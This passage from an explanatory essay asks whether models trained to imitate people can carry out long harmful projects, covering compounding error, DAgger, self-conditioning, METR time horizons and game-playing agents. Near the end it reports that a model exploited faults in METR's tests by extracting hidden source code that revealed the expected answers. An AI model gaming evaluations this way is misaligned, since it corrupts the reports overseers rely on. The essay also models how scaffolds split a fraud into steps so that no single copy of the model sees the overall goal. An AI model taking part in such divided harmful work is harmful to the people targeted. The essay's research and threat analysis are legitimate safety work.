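$$\max_i \prod_t p_i(a_t \mid h_t) \;\le\; \prod_t \max_i \, p_i(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The left side is the chance of success for the one person most likely to carry out the whole plan. The right side is the chance of success if a scaffold prompts the model to imitate the best person for each step. Suppose a fraud needs five steps of persuasion and five of careful bookkeeping. A swindler gets each persuasion step right with probability 0.9 and each bookkeeping step with probability 0.01, and an honest bookkeeper has the reverse probabilities. Either alone would complete the fraud about six times in a hundred billion attempts. A scaffold that switched between copies of the two would complete it about 35 percent of the time.

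The honest bookkeeper and a good copy of him would probably both refuse if they knew what the books were for. But a scaffold can show each copy only its own task, much as Lin's workers do their assigned tasks without worrying about the overall plan. Dictators have relied on a similar division of labour, but they needed a state and thousands of willing officials.

A scaffold can turn harmless writing into a harmful act. A thriller writer may describe a villain sending a threat, and an accurate copy of that writer will produce the same words. If the scaffold passes those words to an email program, the program sends a threat that the writer would never have sent.

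Part of the bound still applies when a scaffold is used. If the imitator is accurate, the scaffold has to build its project from steps that some person could have produced. This limits the insight available at any one step, so a project that needs a new kind of understanding may still stall. It puts no comparable limit on the total amount of harm or on the aim, which comes from whoever writes the goal file. That person may be worse than anyone in the training data.

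## Why a copied policy can fail on a long plan

A scaffold can keep a model working on a plan for weeks, but the plan still fails if too many steps go wrong. This can happen even if the model imitates people very accurately. Small mistakes can lead it into situations that no demonstrator faced. It also lacks knowledge that the demonstrators had but never recorded. And because most people give up on long plans, it may choose its early steps as if it were going to give up later.

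### One mistake and the steps after it

Suppose an imitator learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver who always stays near the middle of the lane. The recordings never show how to get back from the edge. When the imitator drifts to one side, it sees the road from an angle that was not in its training and is more likely to err again. This is called compounding error. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task.

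Let *T* be the number of steps, and let ε be the imitator's error rate in the situations that the expert meets. If a step can cost at most 1, the total expected cost *J* satisfies

$$J(\text{imitator}) \;\le\; J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition with an imitator that never recovers from its first mistake. If its error rate per step is ε, the first mistake comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)<sup>*t*−1</sup>, and the imitator loses that step and all later ones. With an error rate of one in 1,000, it loses about 4.9 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, it would lose an average of only 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

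*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example close to the way language models train. During training, the learner always receives the correct previous item in a sequence, but when it runs on its own, it receives its own previous output instead. By the paper's formula, a 1 percent error rate in training can then produce about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100, rather than the single mistake one might expect.

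Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, has the expert correct the learner's own mistakes. The learner first copies some recordings and then acts for itself. The expert says what he would have done in every situation the learner got into. Those answers join the training data, the learner trains again on everything, and the cycle repeats. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

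With enough rounds of DAgger, the extra cost is roughly *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in 1,000 and *u* = 5, this gives 5. The older bound gives 1,000, which is uninformative because the total cost over 1,000 steps cannot exceed that.

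DAgger is still imitation, since the learner copies the expert's answers and nobody scores the results. But it works well only where people can recover from mistakes. A driver near the edge of the lane can steer back, so *u* is small. A plotter who gives himself away to the police cannot undo the error, which may ruin the rest of the project. In that case *u* is about as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger also needs an expert who is willing to answer the learner's questions, and few people planning a massacre would be.

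### When length stops mattering

The square in the older bound is a worst case, and it disappears under some conditions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic penalty satisfies, for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation,

$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{imitator}) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here *J* is expected reward instead of cost, and *R* is the most reward a whole run can earn. |Π| is the number of policies the learner could end up with, *n* is the number of complete demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of steps does not appear in the formula.

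If a plan earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there are a million possible policies, then with 1,400 demonstrations the imitator's chance of success is at most 0.1 below the expert's, with at least 95% probability (δ = 0.05). This bound is the same whether the plan takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Until the imitator first disagrees with the expert, both have followed the same path. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whether the expert or the imitator is in control, and recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between expert and imitator did not widen as the task got longer, which agrees with the theory. Tests with generated text gave similar but less clear results.

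For the loss not to grow with the plan's length, one of the policies available to the learner must match the expert exactly. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because otherwise a longer plan gives it more to learn. The total reward must stay bounded too. If every step can earn up to 1, the loss grows in proportion to the plan's length.

People vary what they do, which makes them harder to copy. If a plan has a single payoff at the end, this variation only slows the learning, and halving the learner's shortfall relative to the expert takes about four times as many demonstrations. If every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the plan's length, and in the worst case even asking the expert questions does not help.

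A harmful project with one payoff at the end is thus a favourable case for the theory, but hardly any data exist for it. The *n* in the formula counts complete demonstrations, and there are far fewer than 1,400 full records of people carrying out secret projects over several years. A language model can also learn from shorter and more ordinary projects, so it may do better than the formula guarantees, but the formula gives no reason to count on that.

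### A thousand steps at 99 percent

Much depends on whether a single mistake ruins the plan. Suppose that it does, and that an imitator gets each step right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or 0.004 percent. Now suppose that it notices every error and gets one more try. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens once in 10,000 steps, and the chance of success becomes

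$$(1 - 0.01^2)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

The same imitator goes from almost certain failure to 90 percent success only if it notices every error. If it notices nine errors in ten, it succeeds about 34 percent of the time, and if it notices half, about 0.6 percent.

The calculation also assumes that an error does no lasting damage and that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. But if the model got the step wrong because it misunderstood something, it will probably misunderstand it again. If the second try fails one time in five, the plan's chance of success drops from 90 percent to about 14 percent.

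On the other hand, small gains in accuracy extend the horizon a great deal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write the longest task that a model with step accuracy *p* can complete with probability *s* as

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9 percent that rises to about 693 steps. A test of single steps would barely show the difference, though the more accurate model can complete plans ten times as long with the same chance of success.

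### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether errors are independent. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, every Qwen3 and Gemma3 model in the main test made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

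Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The larger that share, the worse the models did on turn 100. Very large models handled a long history well if it was correct, but they still did worse after seeing errors that appeared to be their own. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and they also found it in more realistic agent tests.

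We should expect self-conditioning from a pure imitator that predicts well. A page full of wrong sums was probably written by someone who is bad at sums, so the best guess is that the next sum will be wrong too. A base model that can pick up a murderer's character from a short sample of text can pick up incompetence from its own mistakes in the same way. Making the model a better predictor may make this problem worse.

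Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were about as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all right. They learned to reason this way through reinforcement learning, which may have trained them more to get the answer right and less to continue the text in front of them. Another possible reason is that they worked out each new turn without using their earlier answers. Removing old turns from the context also helped models that do not reason first. A scaffold can do this for a pure imitator, but the imitator then loses whatever information those turns contained.

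### Whether long tasks have a half-life

The adding task is artificial. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked at results on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning from the research organisation METR. He found that a simple rule fits the results fairly well: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Under this rule, each agent's success rate has a half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

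Under this rule, the tasks an agent can do with 80 percent reliability are about a third as long as those it can do with 50 percent reliability. At 99 percent reliability, they are about one-seventieth as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's report of the underlying results, gives a somewhat larger gap than the rule predicts, with tasks at 50 percent reliability four to six times as long as those at 80 percent. Ord took the rule's fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

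People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant half-life would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6 percent at twelve hours, but their actual success rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier errors, but noted that combining results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

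In February 2026 he changed his mind about the agents. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's results that fits a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

where *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With *k* = 1 this is the half-life rule, and with *k* below 1 the risk of failure seems to fall as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

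For a project 20 times as long as *h*, the half-life rule gives about a one-in-a-million chance of success, while *k* = 0.6 gives 1.5 percent and *k* = 0.37 gives 12 percent. None of these figures is reliable, because they extend the curve well past most of the evidence. Still, a modest change in the assumed curve can turn a conclusive argument from compounding error into a weak one.

The apparent fall in risk may not be real either. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like these cannot show whether risk falls during a task, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose that the risk within each task is constant, and that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten hours. About 28 percent of attempts fail in the first hour. Of those that survive ten hours, only about 7 percent fail in the next one, because the agent has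 already failed at nearly all the hard tasks.

Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. If risk is constant within a task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. Succeeding twice is at least as hard if risk falls as a task goes on, and at most as hard if it rises. In METR's older set of results, succeeding twice was easier than constant risk would imply for all five leading models, which is evidence against a falling risk. In the newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

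Zhao lists several assumptions behind this, including that a long task is like a short one that continues. Another explanation is that human time is only a rough measure of how hard a task is for an AI. It is therefore still unclear whether agents trained with reinforcement learning become more or less likely to fail as they get further into a project, and there is even less evidence about pure imitators.

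### A million steps without an error

At least one very long task is possible with a small model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks, and their system made every move correctly.

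Each call to the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, dealt with a single move. The model saw the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the position it would produce. The system asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other answer. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

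$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000, a system that takes the first answer it gets will almost never finish. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes raises the chance of finishing to about 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three, as Meyerson and colleagues did, raises it to about 99.9 percent.

Voting only helps if the model's errors differ from one try to the next. If the model has learned something false, most of its votes will be false too. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. In the full run, though, it had repeated trouble with certain moves, one of which took 18 rounds of voting. They reduced these repeated errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, both signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

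Sinha and colleagues gained little from having models vote on the adding task. One likely reason for the difference is that the Hanoi system gave each call a fresh, very short context, so earlier mistakes couldn't cause new ones.

The Hanoi result shows that a small error rate doesn't necessarily make very long tasks impossible for a language model. It is much weaker evidence about a project like Breivik's. The model received the strategy in advance, every move had one correct answer, and the position on the pegs contained all the information it needed. Breivik had to change his strategy several times, and he could not decide whether a stranger was suspicious by taking a vote among copies of himself. Voting could help with routine parts of such a project, such as bookkeeping, but where the right next step is unclear, most of the votes may go to the same mistake.

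### Guessing what the expert knew

So far we have assumed that the imitator sees everything the expert saw. But people act on information they don't write down, and an imitator that copies their actions can behave as if it had that information. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains how this happens even if the imitator predicts people perfectly.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with a stock trader. She can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, perhaps from private information. She buys before every rise and sells before every fall, so she always makes a profit. An imitator sees her trades and profits but not the information she trades on. If rises and falls are equally common, it learns that she buys half the time, sells half the time and always makes a profit.

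When the imitator trades in her place, it has no idea what the share will do, so it picks at random. Suppose it buys. In all its training data, a purchase meant that the share was about to rise. It therefore takes its own random purchase as evidence of a rise, and expects a profit with certainty. In symbols,

$$P(\text{rise} \mid \text{buy}) = 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\text{rise} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{buy})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

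Here, do(buy) means that someone bought the share without knowing how its price would move. The left-hand figure is the right one for predicting the trader, but an imitator trading in her place should not use it. More data or a larger model would not help, because the imitator's predictions about the trader are already correct.

Language models can do the same thing with facts. In another example from Douglas and colleagues, a model lacks the information to name a research paper's author and outputs a guess, "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so once the name is in the text, the model continues as though Maxwell had written the paper.

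An imitator can write down a guess as if it were a fact, and on a long plan this can remove the reason to check it. A person who writes in her notes that a supplier is reliable has usually dealt with him. An imitator may write the same sentence as a guess and then base three months of work on it. If the guess is wrong, the error will show up only when the supplier fails to deliver, and the plan may fail as a result.

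Ortega and colleagues propose that the system treat its own actions as choices that carry no information about the world, and learn only from what happens afterwards. The trader's copy would then buy, still put the probability of a rise at one half, and revise that estimate when it saw the result. Under broad conditions, a system that acts this way over many rounds will come to act like the expert. But this requires knowing which parts of the record were actions and what hidden facts lay behind them, and ordinary text prediction does not distinguish actions from the rest of the text. The problem is also smaller when the situation reveals the hidden fact, for instance if a news report about the share is in the imitator's context.

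### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues built a game to measure this effect. A player has to set 15 switches to match a secret code, flipping one per turn. The first ten digits are always the same, while the last five change from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and never made a wrong move. A small transformer trained on their games could learn the first ten digits but had to guess the rest.

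The researchers compared the probability the model assigned to the lock having opened with the true probability. On their measure, where zero means no delusion, the model scored 1.39. They then let it play, labelled each game as a success or a failure, and trained it further on those games. Its score fell to 0.18.

However, the model hardly got better at opening the lock. It found the code 16.3 percent of the time before the extra training and 17.1 percent afterwards. A third model, which had learned only from random play, found it 0.05 percent of the time. Most of the skill came from copying the experts, and the extra training mainly taught the model to allow for the possibility that it had failed. That could still matter a lot in a longer task, because an agent that acts as if it has succeeded won't try again.

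### Expecting to give up halfway

Douglas and colleagues describe a second problem, which concerns the imitator's own future. They illustrate it with a three-round game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Choosing three diamonds guarantees a win. Starting with a heart gives a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever the player chooses afterwards. Starting with a diamond and then choosing any heart loses.

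The best opening is obviously a diamond, as long as the player follows it with two more. Suppose, though, that the imitator learned from players who chose at random. Only a quarter of those who opened with a diamond went on to play two more, so diamond openings won 25 percent of the time and heart openings 50 percent. If someone now asks the model to play like a winner, it opens with a diamond with probability

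$$P(\text{diamond} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

After opening with a diamond, the model would always follow through, because every winner who opened that way did. But it opens with a diamond only one time in three, as if a less capable player were going to take over after the first move. It wins two thirds of its games, when it could win them all by always opening with a diamond. A plain copy, not asked to play like a winner, would open with a diamond half the time, usually fail to follow through, and win only three games in eight.

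Like the diamond opening, long projects pay off only for people who keep going. If half of all people start an ambitious project and 1 percent of them finish it, while the other half choose a modest one that works half the time, a model asked to act like someone who succeeds would start the ambitious project only about 2 percent of the time. It would finish every ambitious project it started. When the data comes from a large crowd, the few real planners in it hardly affect the model's first choices.

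A determined user could easily remove much of this weakness. A prompt that describes a person who always finishes what he starts changes which people the model imitates, and so changes what it predicts for the later steps. A file of notes showing six months of steady progress would do the same. The weakness is therefore greatest at the beginning of a project with a neutral prompt.

An imitator trained on written records could also make the opposite error and start long projects too readily, because those records leave out most abandoned projects. Douglas and colleagues' model, by contrast, was trained on every game through to the end, including all the losing ones.

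### Retraining on the model's own successes

Douglas and colleagues prove that a model can escape this trap by training on its own successful attempts. The model acts, someone keeps only the attempts that reached the goal, and the model learns to predict those. Each round changes the probability of action *a* in situation *s* according to

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\; P_{\text{old}}(\text{win} \mid s, a)$$

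so actions that led to more wins become more common. If the original policy gave every possible action some chance, repeating this leads in the limit to an optimal policy. The theorem covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, finitely many situations and actions, and a single reward at the end, and it assumes that the model learns each round perfectly.

In the card game, the model at first opens with a diamond one time in three. It does so half the time after one round of retraining, two thirds of the time after two rounds, four fifths after three, and more than 99 percent after nine. In the example of the ambitious project, the model would take six rounds to reach the point where it chooses the project more often than not.

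Douglas and colleagues tried a version of this on noughts and crosses. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games and asked it to play as a winner against an opponent who moved at random. They then retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games, and repeated the whole experiment four times. A win counted as 1 and a draw as one half. The gap in the table measures how much the model's choice of moves changed when it was asked to win. By the theorem, this gap should eventually shrink to zero.

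| Stage | Score moving first | Score moving second | Gap moving first | Gap moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores improved, mostly in the first round. The gap fell and then rose, and for the model moving first it ended slightly higher than it began. Douglas and colleagues had warned that the gap might not fall steadily, since the theorem applies only in the limit. The results are consistent with the theory, but two rounds on a children's game are weak evidence that retraining fixes this particular problem, and the model may simply have become better at the game.

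A version that was not asked to win improved from 0.57 to 0.77 when it moved first, but fell from 0.33 to 0.32 when it moved second. It had moved first in every game used for retraining, so the new skill did not carry over even to moving second in the same game.

A model retrained on its own successful attempts is no longer a pure imitator. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, because the outcome of each attempt determines whether the model learns from it. In DAgger, the expert still supplies every action that the learner copies. The padlock retraining falls in between, since it kept the failures and labelled them, but its data no longer came from the people the model was supposed to copy.

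Retraining therefore weakens the worst-human bound. At first, the retrained model takes only steps that its demonstrators sometimes took. After many rounds, it may reliably carry out a sequence of those steps that no demonstrator ever completed. If the goal is harmful, the model can become more persistent than the worst person it learned from, because the training removed the tendency to give up along with other obstacles to winning.

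Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could keep these weaknesses on purpose to limit what a powerful model can do as an agent. That might work if only the developer can train the model. It would offer little protection once other people had the weights, since they could retrain the model on its own successes. But someone planning an attack would mostly lack a safe place for the model to practise the attack, and would have to rely on skills it had practised on harmless tasks.

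## How far training on demonstrations alone has got on long tasks

Theory is divided on whether imitators can carry out long plans, so practical results matter. Those results are easy to misread because nearly every impressive AI agent uses some reinforcement learning or search. A few studies measured a system trained on demonstrations alone, then measured it again after adding reinforcement learning or search. Most used games, which can last for tens of thousands of moves and can be scored automatically.

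### Long games learned from demonstrations

NetHack is a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, where one careless move can erase hours of progress. In a 2021 competition, hand-written programs had a median score more than four times that of neural networks. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus investigated why in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023). They recorded over 100,000 games played by AutoAscend, the best of the hand-written programs. AutoAscend switches between eleven strategies, such as fighting and exploring. They trained networks on the roughly three billion recorded moves to predict AutoAscend's next keypress.

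AutoAscend averaged 8,556 points, and the best imitator averaged 1,318, about 15 percent of that. A network with 99 million parameters did worse than one with 51 million. Scores levelled off at around 1,000 as the number of recorded games rose from ten to 100,000. Piterbarg and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not close the gap with the best programs or the top human players.

Imitation learners may struggle partly because AutoAscend's moves don't reveal which strategy it is following. When the researchers added that information to the training data, their simplest network improved from 658 to 931 points. But their best network got worse, so the missing information can't be the whole explanation.

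The pessimism about scale deserves somewhat less weight because each network trained for only 48 hours on one graphics processor. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), Tuyls and colleagues found that NetHack scores rose smoothly when they increased model size and data together. Their imitators scored about 1.5 times the previous best, which is still a small gain compared with the gap of more than a factor of six.

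OpenAI trained a model to play Minecraft using the many web videos of people playing it. Players gather materials and turn them into better and better tools. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, first trained a labelling network on 1,962 hours of play by paid players whose keypresses they had recorded. This network used video from both before and after each keypress, which made the keypress much easier to infer. It labelled 70,000 hours of web video, and a second network learned to play from the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

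This imitator learned to chop down trees and sometimes to make a crafting table, which takes a proficient player about 50 seconds and 970 actions. It made 0.19 tables per hour of play, while the paid players made 5.44, and it got no further towards better tools. Baker and colleagues then trained it to imitate paid players who had ten minutes to build a house. After that it also made stone tools, which take a person 2.3 minutes and 2,790 actions.

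The rate was low partly because nobody could tell the model what to make, and many of the players it copied were doing something else. The house-building recordings probably helped so much because the players in them all had roughly the same goal. It is easier to give a language model a goal, so the Minecraft result may understate what a prompted imitator could do.

### What search adds

Chess ratings let researchers compare an imitator with the players it copied. Each Maia model learned from about ten million online games to copy players in one narrow band of ratings. The weakest model seems to play better than the people it learned from, because copying many players averages out their blunders. But Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points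 below them. It keeps up with them only in very fast games, where people have little time to think ahead.

Jacob and colleagues added search to the same models. The search explores possible continuations, and at each position it next tries the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Here *Q* is the estimated outcome of move *a* in position *s*, and τ is the probability the imitator gives that move. *N*(*s*,*a*) is how often the search has already tried the move, and *N*(*s*) is the total for all moves. The larger *c* is, the more the search favors moves a person would play over moves with the best estimated outcomes.

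With suitable settings, the imitator with search won more than 85 percent of its games against the same imitator without search, in both chess and Go, a difference of about 300 Elo points. Search also improved its predictions of human moves. Accuracy rose only from 51.1 to 51.3 percent for players rated around 1100, but from 53.2 to 54.3 percent for those rated around 1900. Stronger players presumably calculate further ahead, and the imitator alone had failed to copy that calculation.

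The gap was larger in Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. Jacob and colleagues drew the players for each game at random from a pool of eight programs, so an average program would score about 14 percent. The pure imitator scored 7.9 percent. A program that used the imitator's suggestions to search one turn ahead scored 32.9 percent.

None of this required further training, so search is a kind of scaffolding that supplies planning. It works in chess because the rules determine exactly what each move does. Someone planning an attack has no rules that determine how a supplier or a police officer will react, and a search that relies on the model's guesses would repeat the model's mistakes.

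Later work showed that a network can learn much of what search contributes. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the moves in ten million games, then trained a transformer to predict those evaluations. Without searching, the transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Its demonstrator, Stockfish, was much stronger than any human. The result also does not contradict Byrnes's AlphaZero example, because the transformer did not have to improve beyond the play it had learned from.

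### What reinforcement learning adds

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train their Minecraft model to make a diamond pickaxe. This usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes, but the model had ten minutes per game. It earned a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe. Training took about 1.3 million games, or more than 20 years of play.

A network that started reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward. One that started from the imitator's weights learned every step up to building a furnace but never learned to smelt iron in it. The third attempt added a round of imitation on videos of the early game before the reinforcement learning. The resulting model made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of games and found diamonds in almost 20 percent, compared with 57 and 15 percent for people given the same goal. It made a diamond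 pickaxe in 2.5 percent of games, compared with 12 percent for people.

Imitation alone produced a model that could do tasks that take a person two or three minutes, and reinforcement learning extended this to tasks roughly ten times as long. But reinforcement learning needed imitation to get started and depended on it throughout. When the researchers removed a penalty for departing from the original imitator's behavior, the model got stuck on the first few items. They think it forgot the skills it had copied before they could become useful.

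The gains in NetHack were smaller and less even. The table gives the mean scores from Piterbarg and colleagues. An LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network.

| Network | Imitation alone | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 658 | 1,204 |
| LSTM with strategy labels | 931 | 1,551 |
| Transformer and LSTM | 1,318 | 1,326 |
| Transformer and LSTM with strategy labels | 1,151 | 1,346 |

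The best of these still scored less than a fifth as much as AutoAscend. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily make up for weak imitation, at least within two days of training on one processor.

A more recent agent, Dreamer 4, sometimes obtained diamonds in Minecraft without having played the actual game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how it learned a simulation of the game from recordings and practised inside it by reinforcement learning. A would-be attacker might one day rehearse in a learned simulation too, though people and institutions are much harder to simulate than Minecraft.

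### New abilities or better use of old ones

Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only draws out those of the base model has been in dispute since 2025. The usual test gives each model many attempts at the same problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In an invented example, a base model has a 1 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems, so it solves about one problem with one attempt at each and about 92 with 256 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning raises the chance to 60 percent on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The trained model then solves about 30 with one attempt at each, but never more than 50 with any number of attempts.

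Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with few attempts, but with many attempts the base models solved more problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The researchers concluded that the training mostly made the model more likely to use lines of reasoning the base model could already produce.

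*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion after training a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed however many times it tried. This is good evidence that long training can add abilities, but weaker evidence about pure imitators, because the starting model had already learned to reason by copying DeepSeek-R1, which was itself a product of reinforcement learning.

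Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) partly reconcile these findings. They built artificial reasoning tasks so that they knew exactly what each model had seen, and found that reinforcement learning added real ability only when the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. This fits the Minecraft results well. The first imitator had watched people smelt iron, but it was so unlikely to smelt iron itself that reinforcement learning never had enough successes to build on.

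For long projects, the two positions differ little in practice. Suppose a base model takes the right step half the time and a project needs ten right steps in a row. The model will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the chance per step to 95 percent, it will succeed about 60 percent of the time, even though it has learned no new steps. Someone using the model to solve a mathematics problem can draw 1,000 samples and check them all, but someone carrying out a secret plan usually gets one attempt. A pure imitator could therefore have every skill such a plan needs and still be nearly useless for it.

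### Seventy-eight demonstrations

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that a model can become a much better agent from 78 demonstrations, which seems to be the result most favourable to imitation. They trained GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, only to reproduce the demonstrations. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten multi-stage tasks in programming and research, rose from 45.1 to 73.5 percent.

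Sixty of the 78 assignments came from the work of professional developers and researchers, and the team derived the other 18 from changes to public software projects. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the demonstrations, working with four doctoral students. They kept collecting attempts at each assignment until one succeeded, and the records include errors and corrections. The average record was 42,400 tokens long and the longest 152,000.

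The choice of demonstrations mattered more than their number. The same model trained on 10,000 examples from another collection scored 47.8 percent. Training on two other collections lowered its score below where it had started, to 36.7 and 29.2 percent. A developer who wanted a more persistent imitator might therefore benefit more from a few complete records of long projects than from another billion pages of ordinary text.

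But the experiment does not show a model acquiring agency from imitation alone, because GLM-4.5 and GPT-5 had both gone through reinforcement learning before Xiao and colleagues began. The 78 records may have taught GLM-4.5 how to apply abilities it already had. The demonstrator was also an AI system with help from people, so the outcome provides little evidence about copying human persistence.

The improvement was also narrow. On seven other tests of programming and tool use, the model's scores average 45.6 percent after the training and 42.1 before. AgencyBench closely resembles the training material. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their assignments with a project to build the board game Gomoku in five stages, and one of the ten AgencyBench tasks is to build a web version of Gomoku. If that project was among the 78, the model had trained on almost the same task as one in the test.

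### How long a task current models can finish

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how well current agents handle longer tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on every task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

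The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The work must also form one connected task, so solving a thousand one-hour problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. METR's typical long task is close to the adapting part of sustained agency, because it involves fixing a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

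*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that time horizons grew from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 12-hour estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of METR's hardest tasks.

By June, cheating had made estimates of the time horizon unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited faults in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

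In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment with much longer tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information. Models did worse where success was a matter of judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

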